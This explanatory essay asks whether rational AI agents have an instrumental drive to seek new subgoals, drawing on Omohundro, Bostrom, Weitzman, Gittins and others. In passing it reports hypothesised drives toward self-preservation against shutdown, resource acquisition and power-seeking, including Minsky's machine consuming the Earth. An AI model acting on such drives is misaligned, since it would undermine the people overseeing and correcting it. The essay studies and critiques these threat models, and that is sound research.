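# Do goal-directed agents have an instrumental drive to search for new subgoals?

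## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that almost any sufficiently capable agent will have reason to look for new subgoals, because some of them will serve its goal better than what it is doing now. He called this tendency the creativity drive. The claim is part of a larger argument about how advanced AI systems would behave if their designers did nothing to prevent it, which also covers resisting shutdown and gathering resources.

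The claim depends on a distinction between final goals and subgoals. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is a state or task that it pursues because reaching it helps with some other goal. Suppose an agent's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the only way it knows to make them is to cut and bend steel wire. Getting wire and keeping the bending machine in repair are then subgoals.

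This agent could also stop bending wire for a while and look for a better method. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers in the field describe such choices as a trade-off between exploration (trying options to learn their value) and exploitation (using the best option known so far).

To choose between carrying on and searching, the agent needs a way to value uncertain results, and the standard one is expected utility. A utility function $U$ gives every possible outcome $o$ a number for how good it is by the agent's own goal. A probability $P(o \mid a)$ expresses how likely the agent takes that outcome to be if it performs action $a$. The expected utility of the action is the value of each outcome, weighted by its probability and summed:

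$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose an agent has 1,000 hours left and knows a method that makes 100 paperclips an hour. If it keeps using that method, it will make 100,000 paperclips. Suppose it could instead spend ten hours searching, with a one-in-five chance of finding a method that makes 150 an hour. It would then make an average of 110 an hour over the remaining 990 hours, or 108,900 paperclips. Searching has the higher expected output, so finding a better method becomes a subgoal even though no programmer put it there.

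### The argument of 2007

Omohundro presented the idea on 9 September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference on the future of AI. He started from the economists' model of a rational agent, which lists its possible actions, works out their consequences, takes the action with the highest expected utility, and then updates its beliefs based on what happens (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*).

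He argued that even a neural network or a theorem prover would end up behaving like that, because any other way of choosing leaves an agent open to losing resources for nothing. An agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and burn fuel without ever being better off by its own standards. In his version of a theorem from the foundations of economics, an agent with no such weaknesses must act as if it maximised expected utility. Evolution removes only the weaknesses that some rival or predator is already exploiting, but a system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for them in advance.

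This step is weaker than it sounds. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone ready to exploit them, and it saves the effort of correcting them. So the theorem gives an agent a reason to become more rational where its irrationality harms it, but no general guarantee that every system will arrive at the economists' ideal.

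Everything an agent does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), and having more of these helps with nearly every goal. Omohundro described rational self-improving systems as "devices for converting resources into expected utility", and he drew four drives from that picture. Efficiency means getting more out of the same supplies while doing the same tasks, as when the paperclip agent wastes less wire. Self-preservation follows because the agent can't make more paperclips once someone has shut it down. Acquisition means getting more wire, machines and electricity. Creativity means trying to find new subgoals that raise utility, which changes the tasks themselves. The agent might stamp its clips from sheet metal instead of wire, spend a year on metallurgy, or go into an unrelated business to pay for a second factory.

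That is nearly all the argument the talk contains for creativity, which gets one short paragraph compared with several for efficiency. Efficiency also gets its own rule, that an agent should divide its resources so that a little more given to any part would add the same amount of utility. In the paragraph on creativity, Omohundro predicted that these systems will explore new ways of increasing their utility and that this will push them towards innovation, especially where their goals are open-ended. He also thought creativity was a more human tendency than the other three drives.

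He did not define "open-ended", but the natural reading is a goal that no finite achievement completes. Making as many paperclips as possible is open-ended in this sense, while making 32 paperclips seems not to be. The boundary is less firm than this suggests, since Bostrom observed that an agent with 32 finished clips might keep testing them, with ever smaller benefit, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

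The drive was supposed to produce new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes, according to the abstract of the paper behind the talk, Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). *Basic AI drives*, a summary on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, gives more of the reasoning: an agent's success depends on coming up with better ideas, so it will have reason to obtain computing power for raw search and to look for better search algorithms. The wiki also reports that Omohundro regarded signalling (acts that show others what one is like) as a particularly rich source of creativity.

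On this fuller account, the creativity drive overlaps with the acquisition and efficiency drives. Computing power is a resource, so it falls under acquisition, and a faster search algorithm is a gain in efficiency. The 2007 abstract puts algorithm optimisation under efficiency and new algorithms under creativity, but that distinction would be hard to draw in practice. The search for a different task is the only part that the other drives don't already cover, and it makes the claim about subgoals distinct.

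In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He implied no urge or feeling, but Bostrom still found the word unhelpful because it suggests a psychological urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Under Omohundro's definition, only an agent with nothing in its goal against searching can count as evidence for or against the claim. If a designer deducts a thousand paperclips from the agent's score for every hour away from the bending machine, and the agent never searches, that doesn't refute the claim, because the designer has counteracted the drive.

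### Later lists leave creativity out

Omohundro's list of drives varied from one occasion to the next. In October 2007, six weeks after the Summit, his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) named only self-preservation and resource acquisition. In November he announced four drives at a meeting on nanotechnology and AI, but the transcript covers only efficiency, self-defence and acquisition. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, his best-known paper on the subject, does not mention creativity. Neither does his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute summary of that paper he gave in March 2008. Creativity is also missing from the list in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) and from Bostrom's list.

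| Source | What the list contains | Nearest item to creativity |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2007 abstract | Efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, creativity | Creativity |
| Omohundro, 2008 abstract | Self-modelling and self-improvement, clear goals, rational choice, protection of the utility function, self-protection, acquisition and efficient use of resources | Self-improvement |
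| Bostrom, 2012 | Self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, technological perfection, resource acquisition | Technological perfection, cognitive enhancement |
| Omohundro, 2013 | Self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency, self-improvement | Self-improvement |

The version of the 2007 paper on Omohundro's website, which mentions creativity in its abstract, was revised on 21 January 2008. The version of *The Basic AI Drives* there is dated four days later, on 25 January, so the absence of creativity from its abstract shouldn't be read as a change of mind.

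The items closest to creativity each cover part of it. Self-improvement, in Omohundro's usage, means that a system changes its own software or hardware, which is valuable because a better algorithm or faster learning improves everything the system does afterwards. This overlaps with searching for subgoals, but an agent can do either without the other. A paperclip agent could rewrite its code and then bend wire in the old way, only faster, or it could discover stamping without changing its code. Evidence about self-improvement therefore doesn't settle whether agents have a drive to search for subgoals. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the self-improvement drive, and it could be right even if searching for better methods is useful.

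Bostrom's technological perfection fits the example more closely. At its simplest, it means seeking more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs, such as wire into paperclips. Cognitive enhancement adds better reasoning and the collection of useful information. Bostrom noted that both have drawbacks. A technology takes effort to obtain, learn and integrate with existing technology, and an agent that finds knowledge hard to acquire may do better with less of it. He grouped all five items under what he called the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

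The 2013 list includes an exploration drive, but by this Omohundro meant a search for additional resources, above all in outer space, and he put it under acquisition. In the same passage he predicted that systems would develop new ways of using the resources they have, and gave solar and fusion energy as examples. So the list keeps part of what he had earlier called creativity, under another heading.

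### New subgoals, and three meanings of "economic"

The claim is about subgoals and does not imply that an agent will acquire new final goals. If the paperclip agent takes up metallurgy, it has a new subgoal but the same final goal, and it will drop metallurgy once that stops helping. Bostrom argued that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more, but has reason to protect its final goals, since an agent that stopped valuing paperclips would make fewer of them. He allowed exceptions, such as an agent that changes a final goal to make its promises credible to others, or one that drops part of its utility function because storing it takes more resources than it is worth. The argument for creativity does not rest on these exceptions.

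Omohundro remarks that music, love and poetry can arise from this drive. The argument supports the prediction that an agent might make music if music served its goal, for example by attracting customers for its paperclips, but not that the agent would come to value music for its own sake.

Omohundro described the drives as economic pressures. The word "economic" has three meanings in this literature, and he usually uses it to mean that an agent gains, by the standard of its own goal, from following the drives. An article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, explains that a system doesn't have to obey the drives but will do worse by that standard if it doesn't. This is true even of a paperclip agent alone on an island with no market.

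Elsewhere the word refers to competition among agents. Omohundro argued in 2008 that rivals have an incentive to find an agent's irrational habits and use them to take its money, and that this pushes the agent towards rational behaviour. A paperclip maker that never looks for new methods may lose its supply of wire to competitors that do, even if it had calculated that searching was probably not worthwhile.

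Developers' commercial interests are also a separate matter. Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a press release about one of Omohundro's later papers, refers to "military and economic pressures" behind systems that react quickly and without human input. A company might build an agent that searches widely because customers will pay for it, whether or not the searching serves the agent's goal. The 2007 argument for creativity requires only that creativity serve the agent's own goal, and evidence about markets or product strategy can't establish that.

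### Three claims of different strength

The most modest version of the claim is that, for most final goals, some search for better subgoals raises expected utility. Whether it does in a given case depends on the circumstances. If the paperclip agent in the earlier example had 20 hours left instead of 1,000, it would make 2,000 clips by carrying on, but could expect only 1,100 if it spent ten hours searching. Such cases don't refute the claim, which is about most goals and not every situation, but assessing it requires an estimate of how common they are.

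The much stronger claim that the search never ends is not in the Summit talk. "Open-ended" there describes an agent's goals, not its search, and an agent could want paperclips without limit and still settle on one method after a week. AI researchers also use "open-endedness" as a technical term, which *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines formally. Omohundro's Stanford talk has support for both sides. He considered an agent that thinks about what to do, then thinks about that thinking, and so on, and concluded that the regress "bottoms out" when acting has a higher expected utility than more thought. But he also described with approval an algorithm by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that runs the best known method for a problem while searching for a proof that another method is better. Nearly all the running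 time goes to the best known method, and on large enough problems the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible program.

Expected utility theory alone can't establish the further claim that agents people actually build will search in this way. In October 2007 Omohundro acknowledged that no self-improving system of the kind he was analysing existed yet. His argument that other architectures would converge on rational choice applies only to systems already powerful enough to examine and change themselves. One line of criticism denies that the argument applies to real programs at all. According to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so a chess program cannot start pursuing victory by means outside chess, however much computing power it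 has. The piece then raises the obvious objection, that an algorithm could have a wider search space.

The criticism is sound for a program whose designers fixed every move it can consider. A paperclip agent that can only set the speed of a bending machine will never discover stamping, though it may still find a better sequence of speeds. An agent that can write code, place orders and run experiments has far more options to search than a chess program does.

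## When does a fixed goal make it worth looking for new subgoals?

Some search for new subgoals will raise an agent's expected utility if four conditions hold. The agent doesn't already know the best means to its goal. Better means exist, and the agent has some chance of finding them. The expected gain from searching is larger than what the agent gives up by searching. Finally, the goal itself doesn't penalize searching, for example by deducting utility for every hour the agent spends away from the bending machine.

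The paperclip agent makes 100 clips an hour by bending wire. Spending ten hours on a search with a one-in-five chance of raising that to 150 increases its expected output only if it starts with more than 110 hours. With 109 hours, it should keep bending wire, even though it knows as little about the best method, and is as likely to find a better one, as it would with more time. Much of the argument therefore depends on how the value of information compares with the output lost while getting it.

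### Free information

Searching for new subgoals is easiest to justify when the search uses no resources. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by making an observation that uses no resources before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

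Suppose the agent can make clips by bending wire, which always yields 100 an hour, or by stamping sheet metal, which has a one in five chance of yielding 150 an hour and otherwise yields 40. Stamping averages 62, so an agent that has to choose now will bend wire. If it can first run a free test to find out how much stamping yields, it will stamp if the yield is 150 and bend wire if it is 40, for an average of 110. The extra 10 clips an hour are the value of the information, meaning how much better the agent expects to do by learning something before it chooses.

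Good's proof generalises this. Write $p$ for a possible result of the observation and $a$ for an action:

$$\sum_{p} P(p)\,\max_{a} EU(a \mid p)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{p} P(p)\,EU(a \mid p)$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each result separately, while on the right it picks one action for all of them. Picking separately can't be worse, because the agent can pick the same action every time. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. If a government wants to maximise total net income, giving each state the tax regime that suits it best brings in at least as much as imposing any one regime on the whole country.

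The two sides are equal when no result would change the choice. If stamping could never exceed 90 clips an hour, the agent would bend wire whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing. So the theorem rules out harm from free information, but the agent has a drive to search only if there is a real chance it will learn something that changes what it does.

The conditions are also stricter than "free" suggests. Ahmed and Salow explain that an observation is free only if the agent gives up nothing to make it, including time and other opportunities. The observation must not affect anything that determines whether the agent's actions succeed. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means that its new probability for a hypothesis is its old probability for that hypothesis given what it has just learned.

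Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when looking is free. Their first counterexample is an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. An observer can judge its position only to within one step, so if it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the number is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she gives each a 50% chance of winning and refuses both. If she looks when the hand is on 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so she bets on even and loses. If the hand is on an even number, she bets on odd and loses. Since she knows all this beforehand, she does better not to look.

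The example depends on a disputed view of perception, that a person can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what evidence she has received. Ahmed and Salow accept that this view is controversial but say it is enough to show that Good's theorem is not a platitude. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele find that the theorem also does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible decision theories they consider for such agents. None of this gives the paperclip agent a general reason to avoid a free test of sheet metal, but a designer can't assume that every intelligent system will obey the theorem.

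Bostrom adds two exceptions that matter more in practice. The standard model assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, and that other agents can't inspect it. The first assumption fails if the agent has a final goal that involves staying ignorant of certain facts. The second fails if, for example, a wire supplier can inspect the agent's records and offers a discount to customers who are sure to stay. The agent could then lose the discount by reading up on sheet metal, even at no charge.

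### Costly search

Real searches take time, materials and computing power, so the agent also needs to know when to stop searching. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for a simplified case he called Pandora's problem. An agent faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward of unknown size. It knows what resources it needs to open each box and how likely each possible reward is. It can open the boxes in any order and stop at any time, and it keeps only the best reward it has found.

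Weitzman gave each box a reservation price $z$. This is the size of reward in hand at which the agent would be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. If the agent learns the contents at once, $z$ is the number that satisfies

$$\text{cost} = E[\max(X - z,\,0)]$$

where $X$ is the unknown reward. The right-hand side is the average improvement over $z$ that the box offers, counting a disappointing box as no improvement because the agent can fall back on what it has. An agent with less than $z$ in hand expects to gain more than the cost, so it should keep looking. With several boxes, it should open the one with the highest $z$ first, and stop when its best reward exceeds the $z$ of every box still closed.

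His own example is very close to a search for new subgoals. A research department wants a cheaper way to produce a commodity and can develop two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one in five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the best plan is to start with omega, which has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

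The agent should try omega first because a success ends the search and saves the cost of alpha, while a failure leaves alpha available. Allowing for the delays, the reservation prices are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. How far a box's reward might fall below its reservation price doesn't affect when the agent should open it. An agent that can discard its failures therefore has some reason to try long shots early, and might investigate an unfamiliar alloy before a small adjustment to the bending machine. This gives some support to Omohundro's prediction of innovation, as long as a failed search costs no more than its fee.

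### How much search a longer future buys

Under the same rule, the amount of search depends on the time available. Suppose the paperclip agent starts with no method. Each search reduces its final total by 200 clips and finds a method whose output is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 clips a day. When the agent stops searching, it will use its best method for $T$ days.

If it already has a method that makes $z$ clips a day, the chance that the next one is better is $(100-z)/100$, and a better one will be ahead by $(100-z)/2$ on average. Multiplying these gives the expected improvement per day, and multiplying by $T$ gives the improvement over the whole period. The agent should stop at the $z$ where this equals the cost:

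$$200 = T\,\frac{(100-z)^2}{200}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = 100 - \frac{200}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With 100 days of production ahead, $z$ is 80. One method in five is better than that, so the agent can expect to search about five times. With 10,000 days ahead, $z$ is 98. Only one method in fifty is better than that, so the expected number of searches rises to about 50.

| Days of production | Stop at (clips a day) | Expected searches | Expected cost in clips | Cost as a share of expected output |
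|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 98 | 50 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.8 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent's future is a hundred times longer, it is worth doing ten times as much search, so search takes up a smaller share of what the agent produces. An agent with a very long future would look at hundreds of methods and then spend nearly all its time and wire on the one it chose.

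The calculation assumes that searching takes up none of the $T$ days. If each search also took one of the 100 days, during which the agent made nothing, the agent should become less choosy as the deadline approached, settling for about 76 clips a day at the start and about 67 with 50 days left. With 10,000 days, losing a day to each search would hardly matter.

Weitzman listed several things his model leaves out, including a binding deadline, new opportunities that turn up at random, rewards collected during the search, and learning about one box from the contents of another. He warned that the rule does not readily generalise. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, extended it by showing that reservation prices remain the best guide for a large class of agents that learn about their options as they search. The other omissions matter here too. For example, a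 real paperclip agent could keep bending wire while it looked for something better.

### Short deadlines, easy goals and dangerous searches

In the same example, an agent can easily lose its reason to search. With fewer than four days of production ahead, it shouldn't search even once, because an average method would make fewer clips in that time than the 200 a search takes. If it already has a method that makes 70 clips a day, it needs more than about 44 days for another search to be worthwhile. Impatience also shortens the horizon. An agent that counts each day's clips as worth 1 per cent less than the previous day's has an effective horizon of 100 days, so it will stop searching once it has a method that makes 80 clips a day, even if it expects to run for centuries.

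An agent whose goal is easy to satisfy also has little reason to search for new subgoals. An agent that wants 32 paperclips and has a machine that makes 100 an hour will finish in under 20 minutes. Any spare effort would go into checking the clips, as Bostrom pointed out, and checking doesn't require a new kind of task. But a goal can be finite and still very hard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, recall Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers that search through proofs faster. One proof would complete that goal. How much reason an agent has to search depends on how far its known methods fall short of its goal, and they can fall far short of a finite goal as well as an unlimited one.

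Success can also end the search for new subgoals. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there permanently. It then digests part of its own brain, since it has less need to process complex information. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may likewise have little need for its own knowledge.

Some searches are dangerous. Weitzman noted that the discount factor in his full formula can also account for the chance that opening a box causes a catastrophic accident, which wipes out all rewards and ends the search. Suppose each search by the paperclip agent has a 1 per cent chance of blowing up the factory. With 100 days ahead, the agent should stop at about 76 clips a day instead of 80, after about four searches instead of five. With 10,000 days, the stopping point falls from 98 to about 87, and the expected number of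 searches from 50 to about seven. A longer future makes a better method more valuable, but it also gives the agent more to lose. At this level of risk, even an unlimited future would not raise the stopping point above 87.

Bostrom gives similar reasons why even an agent with no serious rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It may foresee no use for the technology, or developing it may take too many resources to be worthwhile for an agent that heavily discounts the future. Its final goal may rule out that line of research, or it may have made a binding commitment not to pursue it. And if it isn't sure of its own stability, it may avoid inventing things that would help a rebellion. Unlike the exploding factory, which was a danger of the search itself, this danger comes from what the search finds.

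### Subgoals the agent has not thought of

Weitzman's agent can see all its boxes and knows the odds for each one. But Omohundro's claim is about new subgoals, and an agent can't assign a value to stamping clips from sheet metal if it has never thought of doing so. Economists call this unawareness. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* distinguishes a lack of information, where someone doesn't know whether a possibility is true, from a lack of conception, where she doesn't know that the possibility exists. In the standard theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, new information can only narrow down a list of possibilities that the agent already has. Good proved his theorem within that theory, so the theorem gives the agent a reason to test stamping once it has thought of stamping, but no reason to try to think of it.

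Economists have tried to extend the theory. Karni and Vierø's *Reverse Bayesianism* models how people revise their beliefs after they become aware of new actions or consequences. The people in that model never expect to discover anything further, however often they have done so before. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) removes this limitation for consequences by adding an outcome that means "none of the above". In its example, two drugs can each succeed, fail, or have some long-term effect that nobody can yet describe, which makes nine possible combinations instead of four. A patient can judge how likely the unknown effect is and how much to fear or welcome it, without knowing what it would be.

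They left anticipating new actions to future work, but the paperclip agent needs to do this. Stamping is a new action, and "none of the above" covers only unexpected results of actions the agent can already take.

A simpler reply is that the agent can estimate what searching tends to yield, without putting a value on any particular discovery. This is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the approach around 1990. They treated a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice, minus what is lost by taking the time to do it. Suppose the paperclip agent has done forty spells of research, each of which meant making 200 fewer clips, and two of them each raised its output by 10 clips a day. On average, a spell has added half a clip a day. If the agent expects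 the next spell to be no different, it should go ahead when more than 400 days of production remain.

That expectation may be wrong, because the easiest discoveries often come first. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies the problem using Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions. The agent knows only some of the actions open to it, but it can also "explore", which may reveal another. The chance of finding a new action depends on how many remain undiscovered and how many times the agent has already explored.

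Repeated failure can raise the chance of success, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the problem. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each place she rules out. A mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof has increasing reason to suspect that there isn't one. If exploring means trying things at random, the chance stays the same.

Halpern and colleagues found that this chance of discovery determines whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally, and how quickly. If the chance is too low, no algorithm can guarantee that the agent will ever do so. If it is somewhat higher, the agent can succeed, but the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The time stays manageable only when the chance is high enough. The negative results hold even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what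 it would be worth, just as a mathematician can know the value of proving a famous conjecture without having the proof. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm works even when the number of undiscovered actions is unknown.

So an agent can still have reason to search for actions it is unaware of, but that reason depends on its estimate of the chance of finding them. In the model, the agent receives this chance as an input. A paperclip agent with a long record of research could estimate it roughly, while one that had never done any would have to guess, and a pessimistic guess could stop it from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it. Searching can also be a poor plan even when better actions exist. Halpern and colleagues advise that if a robot would need exponential time to discover useful movements, its designer should have engineers program them instead.

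### What the resource theorems prove

Omohundro argued his thesis in words, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to express part of it mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and which of its resources to use there. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the best of all possible strategies.

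The theorems concern regions whose state the agent doesn't care about. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for such a region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some more, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than it took to make. Suppose the paperclip agent values only what happens in its factory, and there is iron ore under a nearby hill. If mining the hill is a cheap lunch, and the agent can achieve a better result in the factory with the ore than without it, then every optimal strategy takes something from the hill. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the hill, as long as the gain in the factory is greater than the most the agent could lose on the hill.

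Benson-Tilsen and Soares define resources so broadly that a technique can count as one if some actions are available only to an agent that has it. Stamping could be such a technique. The theorems then imply that an agent will acquire stamping if doing so returns at least the resources spent on it and makes a better outcome possible, even if the agent doesn't value stamping for its own sake. Within the model, this proves that agents will adopt useful new subgoals.

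Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not prove that agents will look for new subgoals. The agent in their model chooses from a complete list of possible strategies and knows exactly what each one will do. It has no better method left to discover, so information is worth nothing to it, and the first of the four conditions for searching fails. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that such an agent is more or less omniscient. They suggest that a version for agents with limited reasoning might reveal further convergent goals, including computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute. Proving Omohundro's creativity drive would require a model of that kind, because an agent can gain by searching only if there is something it doesn't know.

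### From useful to pursued

Showing that a subgoal would be useful also doesn't show that agents will pursue it. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) splits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. Goal realisation is the claim that some subgoals would help with many final goals, and goal pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those subgoals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

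Thorstad objects to the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, but his objection is weaker against searching for new subgoals. Unlike robbing a bank, spending an afternoon reading about sheet metal harms no one and takes only the agent's time, so few other goals would give it a reason to refuse. The objection applies more strongly when the agent decides how to use what it finds. For example, it may learn that the cheapest steel in the district is in other people's fences and still not take it.

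He also objects to what he calls premise shifting, where a theorem proves one claim and readers treat it as support for another. Citing the resource theorems as proof that agents will search for new subgoals would be an example. He finds the theorems themselves plausible but unsurprising, since everyone already knew that an agent with no concern for humanity would not treat it well.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume very little about the people who build an agent, so they describe what might happen if nobody used any judgement in building it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the weight that the agent gives to the region where humans live comes from outside the model, and Thorstad points out that designers could make it large. Designers can similarly restrict searching by setting a short deadline, allowing a small research budget, or giving the agent a fixed list of methods.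 Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for such countermeasures, but his claim then predicts less about the agents that people will actually build.

According to a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that Thorstad reports, making few assumptions about designers also means that goal pursuit holds only for preserving one's options, preserving one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Looking for new subgoals isn't among them. It resembles preserving options, but an agent can keep every option it has without trying to find more. It could leave either more or less to chance, since the agent risks resources on the search but may gain more control over what happens later.

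There is a plausible reason for the omission. If a goal can be anything, some goals will reward an agent for leaving a question unexamined, and others will reward it for sticking to wire. Good's theorem doesn't apply to agents with these goals, because looking itself has a downside for them. People rarely have a use for such goals. A company that builds a paperclip agent wants paperclips and has no reason to make the agent prefer ignorance. The case for searching is therefore stronger for the goals people are likely to give their agents than for goals in general, but it depends on an assumption about designers that doesn't follow from rationality alone.

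## Would a rational agent ever stop searching?

An agent that maximises expected utility can permanently stop searching when it could still find a better option, even if it will act forever. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) gave an early proof, using a firm that chooses from a fixed set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Each day's sales bring in money and also show how customers respond to that day's price.

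*Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that this pricing problem is often equivalent to a two-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms are options with unknown pay-outs. Each play earns something and also reveals a little about the arm, so the player has to balance exploration and exploitation. Rothschild found that a firm following the most profitable plan is not, in general, certain to eventually learn the truth about demand. It may settle on the wrong price and never have a reason to try the right one again. Later economists reached the same conclusion for much more general sets of prices.

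### One failure can be enough

Suppose the paperclip agent knows that its bending machine makes a good clip on exactly 55% of attempts. It also has a stamping press it has never used, and it considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for the press (a uniform prior). It uses one machine at each step. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a clip at the next step is worth 0.9 of a clip now.

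The statistician John Gittins showed how to solve such problems. The agent gives each option a number, now called its Gittins index, that depends only on that option's own record, and always uses the option with the highest number. The index is the success rate that a fully known option would need for the agent to be indifferent between the two. It does the job of the reservation price in Weitzman's search rule, for options that an agent can use repeatedly and learns about gradually. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\tau$ is the step at which the agent gives up on the option, the index is

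$$\max_{\tau \ge 1}\; \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

This is the best average reward the agent can expect from the option over the time spent on it, if the agent can quit at any time. The freedom to quit makes an untried option worth more than its expected reward per try. The press has an expected success rate of only 50%, but using it until the first failure would give an average of 0.68, and the best rule for quitting gives about 0.70. That is higher than 0.55, so the agent tries the press.

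Suppose the first attempt fails. The expected success rate of the press drops to one in three and its index to about 0.50, so the agent goes back to bending wire. The agent learns nothing about the press by bending wire, so it will make the same choice at every later step. Yet the chance that the press is better is still $0.45^2$, or about 20%. Before the agent starts, there is about a one in ten chance that the press is better but the agent will abandon it permanently after one failed attempt.

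*Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reprints some of Gittins's 1979 values for a discount factor of 0.75. An untried option with a uniform prior, which the table counts as one win and one loss, has an index of 0.62. After one failure, the index falls to 0.43. An agent that impatient would therefore treat the press the same way, but a more patient agent would persist longer.

| Discount factor | Index, untried | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures | Chance that the press is better when the agent drops it |
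|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | – | – | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.50 | – | – | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 4% |

For very patient agents, an option's index approaches the highest average reward the agent still considers plausible, as *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves for rewards that follow a bell curve. Such an agent gives up on an option only when it is nearly sure the option is worse. Patience makes a permanent mistake less likely, but an agent that discounts the future at all will still stop after some runs of bad luck.

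Going back to wire is rational given the agent's beliefs, because it expects another attempt with the press to yield fewer clips on average. The agent also has nothing like boredom to make it try the press again after a million identical clips, a point the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has made about such agents in general.

### An idealised agent that stops exploring

The bandit agent has only two machines. Marcus Hutter introduced a far more general agent, AIXI, in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and it gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation it updates the weights. If $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ (a complete plan for what to do after any history) would earn there, AIXI follows the policy

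$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^{\pi}$$

AIXI considers infinitely many environments, so no computer could run it. It is still a useful test of Omohundro's argument because it is about as close as anyone has come to defining his rational agent mathematically, and because, unlike the agent in the resource theorems, it still has something to learn.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards of long-run optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers, its expected future reward converges to the best possible. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal agent can therefore keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time they take up shrinks to zero.

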